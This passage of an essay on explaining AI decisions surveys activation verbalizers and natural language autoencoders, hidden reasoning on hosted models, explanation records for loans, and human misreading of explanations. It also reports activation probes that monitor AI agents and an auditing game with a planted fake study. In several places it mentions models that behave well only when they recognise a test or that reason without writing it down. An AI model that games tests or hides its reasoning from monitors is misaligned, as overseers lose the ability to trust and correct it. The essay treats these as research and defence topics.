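A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it could recover the gist of the original text from an activation and use that knowledge to infer the rest. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found evidence of this in two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, but did not test NLAs (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025, in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning).

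The first test used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT answered 64% correctly from the activations. The same model did equally well when it saw the original text and no activations. A high score on such questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target.

They then trained the target on made-up facts about imaginary people, such as their favourite food. Neither method got a single answer right. When the researchers taught the facts only to the verbalizer, LIT's answers matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these matches may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But a faithful translation would have contained none of these facts, because the target had never learned them.

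Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer could in principle "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes", and that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their own tests. In defence of NLAs, they argue that the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole text, so it has less to draw inferences from, and that it receives no question that could suggest an answer. They call the first argument speculation.

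An NLA's verbalizer also starts as a copy of its target, with the same knowledge. The verbalizer is therefore less likely to add facts the target lacks, but it is harder to tell where its statements come from. In the auditing game, the verbalizer was a copy of the model that had learned from the fake Oxford study, so it could have named the study from its own memory. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way. The NLA failed at a later layer, which suggests that the activation did matter.

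Bazzani and Mossing offer newer evidence for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when it read the document itself. The descriptions therefore contained something that Qwen could not report when asked. Qwen may have already worked these facts out internally, or the verbalizer may have learned to infer them from traces of the text.

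### A description is not yet a reason

Even an accurate description may not explain an answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of features did not help an AI agent predict the effect of changing a prompt, and neither did NLAs or activation oracles. The NLAs' descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers had changed and the behaviour they were studying. But when the change did alter the behaviour, they described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

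### What it costs and what is available

Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B on reconstruction took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using one also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Translating a whole 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical.

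Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and translating the average. This worked well for detecting that a model had made up a result, since the signs were present throughout the invented passage, but badly for finding a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

A company that adapts an open model may not need to train a new NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused existing NLAs on lightly retrained versions of the models those NLAs were built for. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

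Anthropic has released its NLA training code and the four NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested. Anyone can try the ones for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on Neuronpedia's website. Developers can also send Neuronpedia up to 120 requests an hour from their own programs, and each request can cover up to 16 tokens. The release does not include the NLAs for Claude, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit of Opus 4.6.

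## What a platform would have to supply

Most methods for explaining a model require things their users may not have, such as the model's activations, a sensible baseline or the version of the model that made the decision.

| Case | What produces the explanation | Access it needs | How to check faithfulness | Main cost | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores (Clarify) | A separate program | Running the model; a baseline | Change the inputs and run the model again | Thousands of runs per explanation | Developers, lenders |
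| Explainable boosting machine | The model's own sum | The model's curves | Repeat the addition | Some accuracy | Developers, doctors, lenders |
| Letter refusing a loan | The lender | The model version that decided | An official reruns the decision | Staff time, some secrecy | The applicant |
| Steerling-8B | The model's last step | Weights, activations, training text | Suppress a concept and watch the output | A somewhat weaker model | Chat users, developers |
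| Claude on 36 + 59 | The model, after answering | A chat window; weights and activations for the check | Trace the circuit | Hours of work per prompt | Researchers |
| Self-explanations tested by prediction | The model, after answering | A chat window | See whether they predict other answers | Extra questions | Users, developers |
| Chain of thought | The model, before answering | The full reasoning text | Plant hints or edit the text | Longer outputs | Developers, safety monitors |
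| Explainer for Llama's features | A trained copy of the model | Weights and activations | Swap activations, remove hints | Training data | Researchers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model | Weights and activations | Edit the description and watch the behaviour | About 500 tokens per activation | Auditors |

Only the loan letter is written mainly for the person affected by the decision. Checks of a language model's internals require its weights (the adjustable numbers) and its activations, so the developer has to either run the checks or release the model.

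A platform that explained outputs by default, and let customers find out whether the explanations were true, would have to supply:

- access to the model, or to the results of methods that need such access;
- a record complete enough for someone to produce the same explanation again;
- the result of a faithfulness test with each explanation;
- a budget for the extra computation;
- a display that the developers have tested on the people who will use it.

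### What customers of hosted models can see

Feature scores and counterfactuals need only a way to run the model on changed inputs. Integrated gradients also needs the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Circuit tracing needs the model's weights and activations, and searching for similar training passages needs the training data.

Many companies use hosted language models, which run on the developer's computers and send back text. Customers can change a prompt and compare the answers, but they can't trace a circuit or train an explainer.

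Customers don't get Claude's raw reasoning either. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and on many models the field is empty by default. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists this default for Claude Fable 5, so a customer who wants the summary has to change a setting. Customers pay for the reasoning whether or not they receive a summary.

In *Extended thinking*, Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for using summaries. One likely misuse is training a rival model on the text. Anthropic also explained in 2025 that a different model writes the summary, which adds another step where an explanation can go wrong. If Claude's reasoning faithfully mentions the hour of a loan application and the summary leaves it out, the customer reads an unfaithful explanation.

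OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, return their full reasoning. Its hosted models do not, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Some hosted models offer summaries instead. Vercel, whose service routes requests to many developers' models, documents the summary option in a guide that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example.

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning, and therefore not to train it to be acceptable to users, but it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. Showing the reasoning conflicts with leaving it untrained, because customers would complain about parts of it and push the developer to train it.

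Word probabilities would help customers measure small influences on a model's answers. If a model recommends refusing an applicant 70% of the time, and 65% of the time when the hour she applied is removed from her application, a lender that sees only the answers would need about 1,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Probabilities would reduce that number, but one run of each would not be enough for a reasoning model, because its final answer also depends on the reasoning it wrote first, which varies between runs. As of August 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed word probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models.

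Developers could offer more without handing over their models. They could run an autoencoder themselves and return its description, or show the raw reasoning to an auditor, much as the Court of Justice lets an official see a trade secret that the customer may not. The customer would then have to trust the developer or the auditor.

### Records that let someone repeat an explanation

The record for a feature score needs to include the applicant's data, the model version, the baseline, the number of samples and the random seed, the number that determines which subsets the program draws. Anyone with these and the same software can reproduce the score.

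A language model's record needs the whole prompt, including any instructions the user didn't see, as well as the model version, the randomness settings and the full output. Saving the activations, the numbers each layer computes, would take up a lot of space. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces about 131,000 activations for each token. At two bytes each, a decision of 1,000 tokens takes 262 megabytes. After about 60 such decisions, the saved activations would take up more space than a model with 8 billion weights.

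A platform can save money by keeping one copy of each model version and rerunning it when somebody asks for an explanation. Different chips can give slightly different results, so the platform should also record which hardware it used. A lender that uses a hosted model can't keep a copy, so it depends on the developer to keep the old version available.

The tools that produce explanations change as well. Anthropic warns that the way it summarises reasoning may change, so a summary requested next year could differ even if the reasoning were the same. A platform therefore has to save the explanation the customer received and the version of the tool that produced it.

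Financial organisations already need some of this for their own reviews. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that they had to audit every model internally before using it. The auditors wanted to see how small changes in the inputs affected the output, because an unexpectedly large effect can mean the model is unstable.

### A test result with each explanation

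Companies have often judged explanations by whether the feature scores sum correctly. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanation tools in use. In three of them, including a loan model, the organisation used this check. Only one, a program that detects smiles, used a measure of faithfulness. Shapley scores sum correctly whatever the baseline, so the loan model's check could not have caught a misleading baseline.

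A platform could test whether a loan refusal letter gives the model's actual reasons. Suppose the model uses 20 facts and the letter lists four of them as reasons. The platform replaces those four with typical values for approved applicants, individually and in every combination, which takes 15 runs. It also changes each of the other 16 facts, one at a time, to catch a reason the letter left out. These 31 runs would expose a letter that cited card debts when the model had refused the loan because the application was submitted at midnight. They could still miss two unlisted facts that matter only in combination.

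A language model is harder to test because a prompt has no fixed list of facts to change. The platform could instead report the normalised gain, for example that the model's explanations closed 35% of the gap to perfect prediction on 1,000 similar cases. A customer could use that figure to judge how far to trust the model's explanations in general, but not whether a particular one is true.

### How much extra computation?

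An explainable boosting machine needs no extra computation to give its reasons. For a language model, the extra computation depends heavily on the method. In the table below, the original decision takes 2,000 tokens, and tokens are a rough measure of computation.

| Explanation or check (illustrative figures) | Extra tokens | Compared with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-token self-explanation | 200 | 0.1 times |
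| Autoencoder descriptions at 50 tokens | 25,000 | 12.5 times |
| 31 runs with changed facts | 62,000 | 31 times |
| Autoencoder descriptions at every token | 1,000,000 | 500 times |

Self-explanations are by far the cheapest to produce, so a platform that minimised its costs would supply them and skip the checks. A better plan would be to check a random sample of decisions and every decision that a customer disputes. The platform would then have to keep records of every decision, because nobody knows in advance which ones customers will dispute.

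### Engineers read most of the explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and about 30 worked at organisations with some experience of them. Feature scores were the most common kind of explanation, and engineers were the most common readers. Of the eight examples, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the person the decision was about.

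The organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. The explanations often conflicted with what specialists believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidence in the data. Such explanations help engineers find faults but are awkward to send to customers. Some kinds of explanation were too slow to produce on demand, and some could leak private training data. Many organisations had also never decided what an explanation was for. One researcher said that managers strongly promoted explanation, though it sometimes became a formality.

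These interviews are old, and the laws on credit decisions give lenders a reason to write explanations for applicants. But a platform designed for its most frequent users would still be designed for engineers, and even engineers misread the explanation tools.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used an explainable boosting machine and five used SHAP charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38.

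Only four people noticed this, and on average they found 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said about the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready. People read the boosting machine's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and were more sceptical when the boosting machine's charts were false. Some of the researchers had helped develop the boosting machine, but they registered their comparisons before analysing the results.

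The survey gives platforms a strong reason to test their explanations automatically. If data scientists accept charts with misplaced names, a loan officer is unlikely to catch a subtler error.

### When a readable model hides its mistakes

Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at correcting it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some people saw only the model's predictions. Others saw the same predictions and the formula behind them, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

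In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw a model with eight features and no formula. Then everyone saw a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, although the formula showed where the mistake came from.

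The second experiment repeated the result with prices closer to the American average. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people who also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the formula had distracted people from the flat itself.

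These results concern only members of the public and one simple model, and an underwriter who uses the same charts every day may do better. Still, they are evidence against the simplest version of integrated explainability, which displays a full explanation with every output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and showing the model's workings only on request. A lender could do all three and still produce an explanation for every decision.

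The first experiment also shows that an explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them notice its errors. Good results on prediction tests of self-explanations, including Hong and Roth's tests with human readers, are therefore weak evidence that a loan officer would notice when a model wrongly refused a loan.

### Barclays reads the activations of AI agents

Two analysts at the British bank Barclays have tried monitoring AI agents without relying on anything the agents write (Tatsat and Shater, 2026, *Beyond the Black Box*). An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a program that looks up market data or places a trade. A log shows a bad call only after the agent has made it, so the analysts read the model's activations just before each step.

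They used existing networks to break down the activations into features, then trained two small classifiers called probes. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk. For the tool question, the formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

where p is the predicted probability that the step needs a tool, z lists the strengths of the selected features, w lists their weights and b is a starting value. The probe is itself a glass-box model, because anyone can read how much each feature added to the warning.

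The analysts tested the probes on recorded agent tasks from the chip company NVIDIA.

| Result | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether a step needs a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Correct about the level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Always guessing "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls recognised | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

About half the steps needed a tool, so the first probe did much better than chance. The second probe was only slightly more accurate than a rule that never gives a warning, because most calls are low risk. The share of high-risk calls it recognised is a better measure of its value, and it missed almost a third.

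In a separate test, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the first probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. The probe also gave false alarms on the recorded tasks, predicting a tool for 23% of the steps in which GPT-OSS didn't need one.

The reasons behind a warning are less clear. For Gemma, the features that best predicted risk had sensible labels, such as passwords and logging in. But GPT-OSS's top features for the tool question included "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would not tell a risk manager much. Removing the ten strongest features reversed four of ten predictions by the GPT-OSS probe. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only one. These experiments changed only the probe's predictions, so they do not show that the features caused the agent's decision, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge.

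Probes that read the raw activations were more accurate on the same data, but the analysts kept the features because an auditor can inspect them. That choice is worth the lost accuracy only if the labels help someone find faults often enough, and nobody has yet measured that here.

Barclays does not appear to rely on the system in its daily business. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) calls it a research setup. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), the analysts' earlier work on finance, gives their own views rather than the bank's. In early 2026, the bank introduced a control system for its actual uses of generative AI that has 35 controls and involves eleven teams, according to *Barclays built a risk framework for GenAI from scratch*.

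The method also needs a model the bank can run itself. GPT-OSS and Gemma have open weights, but a bank whose agents used Claude or GPT-6 Astra would have to ask the developer to run the probes.

### Can explanation replace testing?

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that explanation is not enough without testing, evaluation and accountability. Students in England protested when they learned that an algorithm had based their exam grades partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Newman also argues that users should not have to judge whether a model's process is good enough, or force a company to change it. Independent auditors and liability rules would relieve them of some of that work.

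*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) concludes that tools for reading a model's internals cannot yet replace thorough tests of its behaviour, because researchers have not solved the problems of making the tools faithful and applying them to large models. Barez and colleagues write that an AI agent that studies only a model's behaviour can produce valuable explanations, if those explanations predict what the model does in new cases. They consider it an open challenge to get internal tools to improve on such explanations.

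The best reply is that behavioural tests have a weakness too. Jack Lindsey, who ran the experiments on injected thoughts, expects them to become less reliable as models do more thinking without writing it down. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 as examples. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's team now gives priority to monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move, from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems.

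Lindsey's reply justifies reading activations as well as testing behaviour, but it doesn't show that reading activations can replace testing. Reading them might reveal that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The tester still has to make the test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes.
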